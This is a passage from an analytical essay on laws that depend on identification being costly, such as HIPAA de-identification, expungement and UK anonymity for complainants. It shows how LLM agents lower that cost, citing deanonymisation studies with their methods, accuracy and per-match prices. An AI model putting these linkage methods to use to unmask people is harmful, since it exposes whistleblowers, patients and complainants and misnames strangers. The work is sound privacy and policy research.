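# Laws that assume identifying people is expensive, and which of them AI breaks first

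## How the cost of identifying people came to do the work of law

Many legal protections depend on people being unable to find out who someone is. Data-protection rules loosen when a record carries no name. Courts shield anonymous speakers, and statutes conceal the names of whistleblowers, protected witnesses and some donors. Outsiders who wanted a name anyway have usually faced a long and expensive search, and legislators who relied on that expense seldom wrote it down. Identification cost is the money, time, skill, data access and legal risk it takes to learn who a person is. Large language models, AI systems that read and write text, are now lowering that cost.

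In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of interviews in which 125 scientists described how they use AI in their research. Anthropic had redacted parts of them to protect the participants, but some scientists still talked about finished projects. A patient reader could have compared those descriptions with the published literature and identified an author, though the work would have been tedious enough to deter most attempts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave profiles drawn from 33 of the transcripts to a language-model agent that could search the web. Checking by hand, they judged that the agent had named nine people correctly and two wrongly. It gave no name for the rest, and each profile cost a few dollars. The agent reduced the effort of re-identification, which means matching a nameless record to a particular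 person, even though the redactions were unchanged.

### What the cost consists of

LLRX's *Navigating the Maze of Criminal Records Retrieval* (1998), a guide for legal researchers, describes how to check an American's criminal record at the time. Most jurisdictions had computerised their records but allowed no remote access, so someone had to go to the courthouse. Where the court had no public terminal, the researcher left a request with the clerk and came back in a day or two. The index often held only dates, case numbers and defendants' names. If the name was common, the researcher had to check every file under it for a matching date of birth.

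That errand includes most of the costs of identifying someone. The searcher has to get the data, search it, work out which candidates fit, and verify the answer before acting on it. The other cost is the risk of sanction where a law or contract forbids the search.

Lermen and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Their software extracts revealing details from a person's posts, searches for profiles that resemble them, reasons over a shortlist, and then rates its confidence, declining to answer when the rating is low. They stress that the models pick up the same clues a skilled investigator would. Noticing those clues now costs less, but software does little to open data that a platform keeps closed, which is why the researchers recommend limits on bulk access to user posts. They expect less from teaching models to refuse, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.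 A cheaper search also does not by itself reduce the fine for an illegal one.

### Surden's argument

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) carefully set out the idea that expense can stand in for a rule before the current technology existed. It starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's point that law, markets, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure, all restrain conduct. Each raises the cost of an act. Law does this through the threat of a penalty, markets through price, norms through disapproval, and structure by making the act laborious or impossible.

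Surden uses the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's definition, under which a person has a right when others have a duty to refrain from some act. If others refrain because the act is too much trouble, the person it would affect is in much the same position as if a statute forbade it. Surden calls this protection a structural right.

Some structural barriers are deliberate, such as a fence or encryption. Others, which he calls latent structural constraints, are by-products of the tools available at the time. His main example is a Social Security number in a paper court file. To find it, a stranger had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through what might be thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did this, so legislators did not need a rule against searching court files for such numbers.

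Policymakers easily overlook the protection that comes from the cost of identifying people, because as long as the practice stays rare, they have no reason to ask why. Surden infers that the absence of an explicit rule is poor evidence that lawmakers meant to leave people exposed, which matters for reading old statutes.

People can break almost any law and face a penalty only later, if at all. A structural barrier stops the act beforehand and needs no police, so while it lasts it can protect better than a statute. But the barrier consists only of cost, so a technology that removes the cost also removes the protection, often abruptly and without any change in legal text. Surden compares this to the repeal of a privacy statute without a legislative vote. He advises policymakers to identify which costs a new technology cuts and which unwanted acts those costs were holding back, a method he tried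 on the radio tags then entering shops. He would restore only the protection worth having, not every lost barrier, because the paper file that hid a Social Security number also slowed honest researchers.

Surden's argument is weak where it claims that society "relied" on a given cost. He has no firm test for telling a cost that lawmakers relied on from one that merely existed, and he concedes that the difference is not always clear. He also leaves open whether his court-file example describes an interest worth protecting, which he treats as a policy question.

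Other writers have described the same mechanism under different names. Hartzog and Stutzman, in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, a 2013 law-review article, argue that internet users protect themselves by being hard to find, perhaps more than by any other means, and that courts and lawmakers have largely ignored this. In a 2013 essay for Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger grant that a determined and well-equipped searcher will always succeed, but say that the effort required deters less committed ones. In a later article, Hartzog and Selinger (2015) define obscurity by the transaction costs of finding or understanding information. The blogger Zvi, in *Levels of Friction*, applies the idea to AI and to law generally. He argues that some friction is essential, and that it can be consistent to accept an activity only as long as it stays annoying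 to do. His examples include lawsuits. If AI makes filing easy, claims that were only theoretical become practical to bring, and the courts may be overwhelmed.

### Practical obscurity in court

The U.S. Supreme Court faced the problem in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a dispute over "rap sheets", the FBI's summaries of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments. The bureau then kept them on more than 24 million people. In 1978 a CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the sheets of four brothers named Medico, whose company was dominated by organised crime figures, according to Pennsylvania investigators. The FBI released each brother's file after he died but refused to release that of the survivor, Charles, according to *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), an article in the Reporters Committee's own magazine, *The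 News Media & The Law*.

The requesters relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers law-enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to cause an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy. Charles Medico's arrests and convictions, if he had any, were public events, and courthouses would hold the records. The question was whether he could have a privacy interest in a list of public facts.

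The appeals court thought his privacy interest was minimal at best, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He pointed out that 47 states placed substantial limits on access to such summaries, even though the individual events in them were public. He also reasoned that the facts could not have been freely available, since the government had paid to compile the files and the reporters had needed the Freedom of Information Act to ask for them. The Court borrowed the government's phrase "practical obscurity" for the interest at stake, which is the protection people have when information about them is available but hard to find or combine. It held that the FBI could withhold rap sheets on private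 citizens as a category, since they reveal little about how an agency does its job.

The difficulty of finding personal information, which had protected people without any rule, became a legal reason to refuse disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), guidance to federal agencies, extended this reasoning beyond rap sheets, so that limited public availability would no longer disqualify a personal fact from protection under the Freedom of Information Act's privacy exemptions.

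Advocates of open government disliked the ruling, and one of their objections shows how little it protected Charles Medico. Davis (2001), in *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, quotes a scenario from the information-law expert Harry Hammitt. A news organisation sends reporters to courthouses around the country, collects the public records and builds a database that returns anyone's criminal history by name. Hammitt thought this would be lawful, and he found it absurd that the government could not release the same information. The ruling bound only federal agencies answering information requests, so Medico's only protection against everyone else was the cost of collecting the records from courthouses.

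The Court's reasoning also depends on criminal histories being hard to assemble. If anyone could compile one in a minute, the Court could no longer infer that the information was private because it was hard to obtain, and the FBI would be withholding what a search engine supplied. Utah's Judicial Council recognized this in 2004, when it considered putting court records online. It valued practical obscurity "as things stand today" but allowed that the notion might turn out to be quaint. A protection that loses its premise in this way has failed in the sense used here, because although its text is unchanged, it no longer gives people what they relied on it for, or officials can no longer apply it as intended.

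Medico's case differs from that of the scientists in that the reporters started with his name and looked for facts about him, while someone trying to identify the speaker in an anonymous transcript starts with the facts. Both use largely the same technique, linkage, which means joining two sets of data because they concern the same person. Anything that makes linkage easier therefore helps both.

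### When an attempt is worth making

Surden repeats a standard proposition from the economics of crime, that people break a law when they expect to gain more than they expect to lose. Applied to identification, it gives a simple inequality. An actor tries to identify someone when

V × p > C + S

V is what a correct match is worth to the actor, in money or anything else the actor values. The chance that the attempt produces a correct match is p. C is the practical cost of trying, in money, time, skill and access to data. S is the expected penalty, the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The identification cost is C plus S.

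In an invented example, an investigator spends $2,000 on each person sought, succeeds half the time, and runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $50,000 fine. The expected penalty is $50, so each attempt has an expected cost of $2,050 and is profitable only if a match is worth more than $4,100. In a second case, software does the same work for $5 with the same success rate. The figures in the last column are also invented and describe a population in which a few people are valuable targets and most have very little value as targets.

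| Situation | C | S | A match must be worth more than | People within reach, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator, fine possible | $2,000 | $50 | $4,100 | 2 |
| Software, fine possible | $5 | $50 | $110 | 100 |
| Software, no fine | $5 | $0 | $10 | 900 |

The fine is about a fortieth of the deterrent in the first row and nearly all of it in the second, although the legislature has done nothing. Keeping the old threshold by law alone would require raising the expected penalty from $50 to $2,045. That would take either a fine of just over $2 million at the same odds of punishment, or the same fine imposed on about one offender in 24 instead of one in a thousand.

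The inequality also clears up an ambiguity in Surden, who describes the loss of structural protection as gradual in some places and sudden in others. For a single person the loss is sudden, because identifying them is either worth the cost or not. For a population it depends on how the values of V are spread and how fast C falls. A slow decline in C exposes people gradually, while a drop of several hundredfold exposes most of them at once.

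Real actors fit the model loosely. A stalker may set no limit on V. A firm that processes a million accounts in bulk does not choose its targets in advance. The inequality also omits the harm that a wrong match does to a stranger, which an actor who does not care about mistakes will ignore.

### Accuracy, and the difference a name makes

Precision and recall measure how well a method identifies people. Precision is the share of the names it gives that are right, and recall is the share of all targets that it names correctly. If an attacker tries to identify 200 people, gives 100 names and gets 90 right, precision is 90 per cent and recall is 45 per cent. Withholding names in doubtful cases usually raises precision and lowers recall.

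Both depend on the candidate pool, the set of people the attacker is searching. A coin toss picks the right person from two candidates half the time, but finding one person among 10,000 takes strong evidence. Whether the target is in the pool at all matters just as much. Suppose a method correctly names half of the targets who are in the pool, gives a wrong name for another 5 per cent of them, and also gives a name for 5 per cent of the targets who are absent. When every target is present, about 91 per cent of its answers are right. When only one target in a hundred is present, about 9 per cent are right, because most of the names it gives are for absent targets. An employer hunting for the source of a leak often avoids this problem, because the source is almost certainly among the few people who had access to the document.

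The law also distinguishes pseudonymisation from anonymisation. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes or handles while someone still holds the means to reverse it, as when a hospital swaps names for numbers and keeps the key. Anonymisation processes data until the chance of identifying anyone in it becomes insignificant. Statutes often connect the two with an identifiability test of whether someone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. Cost matters to this test because it affects which means are reasonably likely.

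Removing names may not make a text anonymous, because a reader can link it to a person without a key. Lermen and colleagues recall the best-known demonstration, in which computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched nameless Netflix ratings to public film-review profiles using a handful of shared preferences. The Supreme Court had noticed a similar problem in an earlier case, which it discussed again in Reporters Committee. The Air Force Academy used to post summaries of disciplinary cases on 40 squadron bulletin boards, usually with the names removed. An outsider could not tell who the cadet was, but a fellow cadet who knew the rest of the story might recognise him. Whether a text is anonymous therefore depends on what its reader already knows or can easily find out, and an AI agent that gathers scattered facts about a cadet gives an outsider more of what a classmate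 would know.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how these protections fare as identification gets cheaper. Statutes show where legislators made a protection depend, openly or by implication, on identification being difficult, but not how searchers behave. Experiments measure cost and accuracy directly, though mostly on people who were not hiding. Lermen and colleagues, for instance, drew one sample from users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, and they warn that such samples may overstate recall. Court rulings show what judges do when someone disputes the assumption that identification is difficult, including when they will order an unmasking, the forced disclosure of an anonymous person's identity. These rulings cover only the disputes that someone had the money and courage to bring. Case records of whistleblowers, witnesses and donors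 show which methods have exposed people in practice, but they omit anyone who was identified quietly and never confronted. Forecasts can rank the protections in order of likely failure, but they are only as good as the cost measurements and case records behind them.

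## Statutes: how to find the cost assumption in a legal text

Surden advised starting from a new technology and working out which costs it cuts. A reader who starts from a statute has to work in the other direction, from the rule to the practical difficulty that supports it, and four questions help with this.

The cost assumption in a statute is likely to be the fact that makes the rule work when nobody enforces it. For example, a hospital that publishes a table of ages and diagnoses without names cannot watch everyone who reads it. Its patients are safe mainly because most readers have no list of names to compare with the table, or would not bother to make the comparison.

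A statute may express the cost assumption in words about effort, cost or likelihood. Common examples are "readily", "reasonably likely" and "very small risk". Words like these let a judge or regulator take account of a fall in cost without new legislation.

Does the rule bind the holder of the data, the person who receives it, or anyone who identifies someone? If it binds only the holder, a stranger who works out a name runs no legal risk under that rule, so S is zero in the inequality given earlier.

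A legal standard can be a list fixed at enactment or a test applied afresh in each case. The UK's *Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992* has contained both. For the period before anyone was accused, the original Act barred publishers from giving a complainant's name, address or picture where this was likely to identify them. Parliament later replaced that list with a ban on publishing any matter likely to identify the complainant.

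### Four types of law

The answers sort statutes into four types. One is the moving test, which refers to the likelihood or effort of identifying someone and is judged under present conditions. As identification gets cheaper, the law's duties cover more information. The law fails when so much counts as identifying that nobody can apply it as intended.

When a statute gives a fixed list of the details that people must remove, a data holder can still comply fully after the remaining details become enough to identify someone.

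A single gate closes one route to a name, such as a government file or a subpoena to a website, and leaves the others open. Because a searcher will take the cheapest route, the practical cost is

C = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

where each term is the cost of one route. Suppose a court file costs $50 to find and a newspaper archive costs $400 to search. Sealing the file raises C from $50 to $400. If software can search the archive for $2, sealing the file changes nothing. Court tests for unmasking anonymous speakers are gates of this kind.

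A statute can assume that identifying people is expensive without saying so or blocking any method a searcher would use. Judges then have no words to reinterpret, so the remedy has to come from a legislature.

The table sorts eleven laws by the mechanism that does most of the protecting. Several of them mix types.

| Law | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, identifiability test | Moving test | Its preamble refers to the cost and time of identification and to available technology |
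| US health privacy rule, expert determination | Moving test | An expert must judge the risk of identification "very small" |
| UK *Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992*, as amended | Moving test | Publishers must judge what is likely to lead the public to a name |
| US health privacy rule, Safe Harbor | Frozen list | Holders remove 18 kinds of identifier |
| US federal rule on redacting civil court filings | Frozen list | Filers shorten certain numbers, birth dates and children's names but leave the story |
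| US state sealing and expungement laws | Single gate | Officials close the state's copy of a record, while other people keep theirs |
| US Driver's Privacy Protection Act | Single gate | It restricts motor-vehicle offices' files but not other ways of naming a driver |
| US Inspector General Act, whistleblower clause | Single gate | The inspector generally withholds the name, but the employer can still try to work it out |
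| US tax rules on charity donors | Single gate | Public copies of most charities' returns omit donors' names, which may appear elsewhere |
| US witness protection statute | Unstated cost | A new name works only while nobody connects it with the old face |
| Rules opening paper court files to the public | Unstated cost | Nothing but the trip to the courthouse kept strangers from reading them |

### Health records: a list and a test in one rule

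The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) limits what health providers, insurers and their contractors may do with information that identifies a patient. These limits no longer apply once the holder de-identifies the information. The US Department of Health and Human Services explains the two permitted methods in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012).

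Under Safe Harbor, the holder must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs and every element of a date except the year. The list also covers places smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if they cover more than 20,000 people. The holder must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone.

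The list had good statistical support when applied to tables of data. HHS cites estimates that full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04 per cent. Removing the day and month of birth and the last two ZIP code digits therefore blocks most linkage to a public register such as a voter roll.

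The actual-knowledge condition could have kept the list up to date, but HHS reads it narrowly. A hospital fails the condition if a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, or if someone has told the hospital that the recipient has an algorithm that can identify patients. Having read studies of re-identification does not count, because HHS does not expect a hospital "to presume such capacities of all potential recipients". Here HHS comes close to stating the cost assumption openly. The assumption was reasonable in 2012, when only a few specialists had the capacity, but it is much weaker now that an agent can do the work for a few dollars a profile.

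The last item on the list, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", is somewhat open to interpretation. HHS's example of a unique characteristic is a single revealing fact, again a university president's job. A combination of ordinary details fits the wording less easily.

Expert determination, the alternative method, accounts much more directly for the cost of identifying someone. A person with statistical training must find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, is "very small", and must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical threshold, but it notes that voter rolls were free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might consider the same data riskier in North Carolina.

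Some experts put a time limit on their certificates because technology changes, although the rule does not require one. When a certificate lapses, an expert reviews only future releases. Copies already released stay in circulation, and HHS says that the lapse does not by itself mean they are no longer adequately protected.

### Notes that pass the list

Clinical notes are harder to de-identify than tables because a doctor may write anything in them. HHS applies the same list of 18 identifiers to notes, but concedes that a narrative about a patient's history or lifestyle may readily allow identification. It relies on the actual-knowledge condition to address that risk.

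Software usually does the removal, and its quality varies. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes a case in which a model trained on one collection of notes found 39 per cent of the names in another, while dictionary-based tools found 97 per cent.

The larger problem, which better software would not solve, is the information left in a correctly scrubbed note. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who is pregnant and loves dressage. Even without the birth date and ZIP code, a reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in an affluent area.

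They tested the idea on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. After removing identifying details from the notes with a standard tool, they trained a language model to predict six facts about each patient: sex, borough, local income level, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. They then picked a patient at random from those in a database who matched the predictions. The best version of the attack named the right patient 0.34 per cent of the time, about 37 times the rate for guessing the most common values.

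In a separate test, a model predicted patients' boroughs with an AUC of 82.8 from the full notes, 78.4 from the scrubbed notes and 58.6 from the diagnosis alone. An AUC of 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect ranking. Scrubbing therefore removed little of what the model used, and a medical record is no longer useful if the diagnosis is deleted too.

The attackers had the hospital's own records for training and a complete list of patients to search, which made the test easier for them. But their model was a small one from 2018, and they made no attempt to choose intelligently among the matches. Jiang and colleagues expect an agent with web access to do better, but they did not test one. *DIRI* (2024), an earlier study that used large language models, correctly matched 9 per cent of patients in a database of several thousand after masking every identifier that current tools detected. The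 smaller candidate pool probably explains part of the difference.

The rule leaves the expert to decide whether 0.34 per cent is "very small". That figure may be acceptable as an average but misleading for a patient with a rare disease. Safe Harbor does not require anyone to judge whether the risk is very small. In *Navigating open data sharing and privacy*, Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025) still consider re-identification by outsiders unlikely, but they also review studies in which software recognised individuals from heart traces, usually with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Researchers post such traces openly because they think nobody is likely to link them to a name. An attacker would still need a named trace for comparison.

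Legal commentators have begun to treat de-identification as temporary. The privacy lawyer Jacqueline Klosek calls it a temporary technical condition in Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn't a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, agrees and recommends recurring assessments. In 2025, Weinbaum and Kamp held that whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it. Their *In these changing times, anonymization cannot keep up with AI* revises that view because the technology moved faster than they had expected.

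Klosek also writes that the legal question is shifting from whether someone removed the identifiers to whether a capable actor could realistically identify people. Her example is the US Justice Department's 2025 Data Security Program, which restricts certain transfers of bulk data abroad and generally does not exempt de-identified data. Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor, however, removing the listed identifiers is still enough unless the holder actually knows that the remaining information could identify someone. HIPAA also does not bind an outside recipient who then identifies a patient. HHS does not require the holder to make recipients promise not to identify patients, though a contract or a state law, such as California's, may forbid it.

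### Sealed and expunged criminal records

Sealing hides a criminal record from the public but leaves it open to the police and some other agencies, while expungement removes it. *Chasing a Clean Slate* (Lageson and Corda, 2024) reports that more than two-thirds of US states had passed laws creating or expanding such relief by 2024. Either kind of order applies only to the state's copy of the record. These orders gave people a fresh start because the other copies, in newspaper libraries and people's memories, were hard to search.

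The database that Hammitt imagined, built by collecting court records from around the country, now has commercial counterparts. The National Consumer Law Center's *Zombie Records* (2022) reports that about 94 per cent of employers and 90 per cent of landlords run criminal background checks. Many buy reports from screening companies that copy online court records or purchase them from brokers. Sharon Dietrich, in an account summarised by the Collateral Consequences Resource Center, describes companies that keep their own databases and sometimes report expunged cases long after the courts have removed them.

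An industry representative told The Markup (2020) that its members do not report sealed or expunged information "if they know" its status. A company will not know if it never compares its old copy with the court's current list. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires screening companies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. Lageson and Corda think this standard leaves companies considerable room to defend a report containing a cleared record. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in January 2024 that companies without procedures to keep such records out were breaking the law. It withdrew that advice in May 2025, but the statute remains in force.

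Most of this damage to expungement came from the easy copying of records, and little of it from AI. Language models also make it possible to use sources that were never databases. An AI agent can find an old local news story about an arrest, compare the age, town and employer with a job applicant's history, and infer the conviction from the story and a gap in employment. Expungement orders don't cover any of these steps.

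Cheaper matching may also spread errors. In *Criminal Data Function Creep*, Lageson (2026) examined the public and private criminal records of 104 New Jersey residents and interviewed them. Some of the data was incorrect or misleading, and some was inaccessible to the people it described. Automated matching hides where an entry came from, so someone with an expungement order cannot easily enforce it against the source. Many of the people she interviewed gave up trying to challenge their entries.

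AI is also making record-clearing orders easier to get. OPB's *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment* (2026) reports that Rasa, a company with a record-clearing app, has helped clear the records of 34,000 people in Utah, Arizona and Pennsylvania since 2022. Its founder estimates that a legal aid organisation might serve a few hundred people a year. The law professor Colleen Chien estimated in 2020 that at least 20 million Americans could clear some or all of their records under existing law. Some states have laws that clear records automatically, without an application, but Chien (2025) found that their compliance was "far from perfect". Lageson and Corda note that about 30 per cent of the FBI's rap sheets lack the final outcome of the case. More people will probably hold these orders, with less protection from each one.

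### "Jigsaw" identification in the UK

The *Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992* prohibits publishing, during a complainant's lifetime, matter "likely to lead members of the public to identify" that person as the alleged victim. *Sexual offences*, Channel 4's guidance for programme makers, explains that the protection continues even if the complainant withdraws the allegation or a court acquits the accused.

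Editors worry most that readers will combine reports. Suppose one newspaper names a defendant but omits his relationship to the complainant. Another omits his name but reports that a man of his age from his town is accused of abusing his stepdaughter. Neither report alone identifies her, but someone who reads both can work out who she is. British lawyers call this kind of linkage jigsaw identification.

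A case against *The Sun* shows how much readers' knowledge counts. The newspaper printed a photograph of the girl in the case of the footballer Adam Johnson, with an egg-shaped blank in place of her head. The judge accepted that the breach was not deliberate but convicted the editor because people who had seen the original photograph on Facebook could recognise it. The editor had to pay a £1,300 fine and £1,000 to the girl. The law firm Foot Anstey explains that the newspaper had considered whether a stranger in the street could identify her, but the test also includes people who know her.

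That reading makes the British test more robust than Safe Harbor. Publishers already had to allow for what acquaintances know, so it matters less that strangers can now learn some of it from an AI agent. The test also covers more as reports become easier to combine, but this restricts open reporting, because an editor who cannot predict what other outlets will print, or what software will infer from it, has to leave out more.

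Courts already remove details that could identify an anonymised person when combined with other information. In the High Court's *BAL -v- KNZ (anonymity order)*, the judge concealed a second party's name because that person was related to the accused, the complainant's former partner. Judges also use AI to help produce anonymised judgments, according to the senior judge Sir Colin Birss in Legal Futures' *AI helping judges avoid jigsaw identification and inconsistencies*. Software that helps readers combine identifying details can also alert judges to those details before publication.

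The statute can do little about what is already in print. Kultura Press' *Reforming Media Contempt in England and Wales* (2025) discusses the trial of the nurse Lucy Letby, where orders under a different statute prevented the press from identifying the babies she was accused of murdering. Journalists had lawfully named all of them before the judges made the orders. The commentary objects that reporters and publishers bear the risk of breaching such orders.

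Reform has not yet addressed the test itself. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, excluded the substantive law of reporting restrictions and anonymity orders from its *Contempt of court terms of reference* (2025) and considered only breaches. The Law Commission's *New framework to modernise contempt of court laws* acknowledges that the law has not kept up well with online communications.

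The 1992 Act also has a gap that matters more as AI improves. It covers only publication, meaning communication to the public or a section of it. A person who works out a complainant's name and tells nobody commits no offence under the Act, and an AI system's private answer to one user is hard to describe as a publication.

### Whether lawmakers relied on the cost

Surden had no firm test for whether lawmakers relied on a cost, and the four questions don't provide one either. Nearly every rule works partly because of people's ignorance or lack of interest, so the first question always has some answer, and a determined reader could find a cost assumption in almost any rule.

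Proof of reliance on the cost assumption has to come from outside the text, and the three examples differ in how much they have. The proof is strongest for HIPAA. Jiang and colleagues trace the design of Safe Harbor to the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who had linked scrubbed records to the governor of Massachusetts. The regulators were therefore responding to a known linkage method, and they later wrote about the price of voter rolls. In the UK, the move from a list to an open test suggests that Parliament found the list too narrow, but it is not direct evidence about the effort readers would make.

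There is little evidence that legislators were thinking about newspaper archives when they wrote criminal-records laws. The motives Lageson and Corda trace from the 1950s onwards are rehabilitation, fairness and, more recently, data privacy, and a legislator could hold all of these without considering the archives. This uncertainty matters to a judge interpreting an old statute, but much less to someone predicting whether the statute will still protect people.

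### Secrets or conduct

A more basic objection is that many of these laws govern what people may do with information, regardless of who knows it, and were never meant to keep it secret. A doctor's duty of confidence does not end because a neighbour has guessed the diagnosis. If that is the purpose, easy identification does not undermine the law, and the right response to abuse is enforcement.

HIPAA's de-identification rules don't fit this view well. The Privacy Rule governs conduct, but its duties end once the holder has de-identified the data by either approved method. HIPAA then doesn't restrict what an outside recipient does with the data, so the patient's privacy depends on how hard it is to identify them.

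Expungement is a better example of the cost assumption. Its supporters speak of forgiveness, and an order changes how the state treats a person even when a private copy of the record survives. The law also regulates conduct by requiring screening companies to be accurate. But supporters hope expungement will help people get jobs and housing, which usually depends on an employer or landlord not finding out about the record. A landlord who runs a private search and refuses an applicant without giving a reason is difficult to catch.

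The British law fits it best, since the offence is publishing and the Sun's editor was guilty even though some readers already knew who the girl was. A prosecutor could bring the same case however easy identification became. Yet the European Audiovisual Observatory, which reports on media law, says the Act is meant to encourage victims to come forward and to spare them further trauma in court. A woman deciding whether to go to the police may care less about the newspapers than about her colleagues, any of whom could privately ask an AI system who the complainant is.

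## Experiments: what it now costs to identify someone

Researchers have measured the cost of identifying people mostly by trying to do it. The early attempts, now a historical baseline, used tabular data. In the late 1990s Sweeney took hospital data on state employees that a Massachusetts agency had shared without names and compared them with the Cambridge voter roll, which she bought for $20. Both files gave birth date, sex and ZIP code, and only one voter matched the governor on all three. She later estimated that those three facts single out 87 per cent of Americans. Lermen and colleagues still cite that figure, although HHS's guidance is more cautious.

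The Netflix attack took more ingenuity. Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote an algorithm that scored each anonymous subscriber by how closely their ratings and dates matched a public profile. It gave extra weight to rarely watched films and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second-best.

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, published by Khaled El Emam and colleagues in 2011, found 14 known attacks. On average, attackers had identified about a quarter of the people, and about a third where the data concerned health. But most of the studies were small, and only two of the attacks were on data that met a recognised de-identification standard. The one on health records identified about 0.013 per cent of patients. That was good evidence that the standards worked against the attackers of the time, who needed specialist skills. Jiang and colleagues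 reached 0.34 per cent on scrubbed hospital notes, about 26 times as high, though notes reveal more than tables and their attackers had a full list of patients.

### Old attacks without the specialist

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether general-purpose AI agents could repeat the old attacks from plain instructions. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random from the Netflix data and copied two to eight ratings from one of them. They changed about half of these by a star, shifted the dates by up to three weeks, and told the agent to find the subscriber. The agent could write and run code but not search the web.

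With eight ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right subscriber 99.0 per cent of the time, against 98.3 per cent for the original algorithm. With two ratings, GPT-5 scored 79.2 per cent and the algorithm 56.0, or 60.2 when the researchers let it tolerate a larger error in the dates. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored 53.3 per cent with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples, so the advantage on sparse data was specific to GPT-5. Both models saved the work of designing a method. The task was easier than a real search in that the pool was small and always contained the right person.

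The same team also tested the search histories that AOL published in 2006 under code numbers. They removed histories in which people had looked up their own names, then chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers could confirm ten of them from public evidence. Because the team picked histories rich in clues, this result doesn't give a rate for AOL users in general. The histories were twenty years old, and AOL could do nothing about copies already in circulation. Once the agent had attached a name to a history, any searches in it about illness, debt or a family crisis could be linked to that person.

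### The cost of a correct name

Lermen and colleagues ran the clearest test of matching an unnamed profile to a real name. They took 338 Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn pages, summarised what each had posted, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others, so its recall was 67 per cent and its precision 90 per cent. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall ranged from 25 to 52 per cent and precision from 72 to 90 per cent.

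Each profile cost between $1 and $4. Dividing that by recall gives a cost per correct match of about $1.50 to $6 for the Hacker News users and about $4 to $15 for the scientists in Anthropic's interview transcripts, where the agent named 9 of 33.

Comparing the agent's cost with a human investigator's requires an hourly rate and a number of hours. Lermen and colleagues say only that the task could take an investigator hours. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) hired private investigators for a later study, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*. The investigators' average rate was $72 an hour, according to a Russian news report, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026). The table uses that rate and assumes that an investigator would succeed as often as the agent did on Hacker News.

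| Searcher | Cost per profile | Share correctly named | Cost per correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Hacker News users | $1 to $4 | 67% | $1.50 to $6 |
| Agent, interviewed scientists | $1 to $4 | 27% | $4 to $15 |
| Investigator, one hour each | $72 | 67% (assumed) | $108 |
| Investigator, three hours each | $216 | 67% (assumed) | $323 |

If an investigator needs three hours per profile, the agent is 54 to 216 times cheaper. Even if the investigator needs only one hour, the agent is at least 18 times cheaper. Under the inequality given earlier, ignoring any fine, a Hacker News user's name now has to be worth only about $6 to justify the search.

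These figures exclude the cost of checking the agent's answers. If someone at the same hourly rate spent 15 minutes confirming each name, right or wrong, that would add $18 per name, or about $20 per correct match, which is several times the cost of the search. An actor who needs to be certain, such as a newspaper, will pay for this. A harasser may not bother, and the 25 wrongly named people would suffer the consequences.

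The Hacker News users had also never hidden their identities, so $6 is closer to a minimum than to a typical price. The interviews are more realistic because the participants expected confidentiality, but the researchers had no list of the participants' true identities to check the matches against.

The computer scientist Tianshi Li had earlier recovered 6 identities from 24 transcripts of the same interviews. Ko and colleagues also found 6, but could not tell whether they were the same people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) then examined all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had released, with office workers and artists as well as scientists, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The scientists could be identified because they described research they had also published. Someone who talks to an interviewer about spreadsheets leaves much less to look up, and the redaction appears to have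 worked for most of the 1,250. Ko and colleagues had similarly limited success with everyday chatbot use. They asked an agent to identify the users in 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from at most 12 people, and it correctly named one of them.

### One person among thousands

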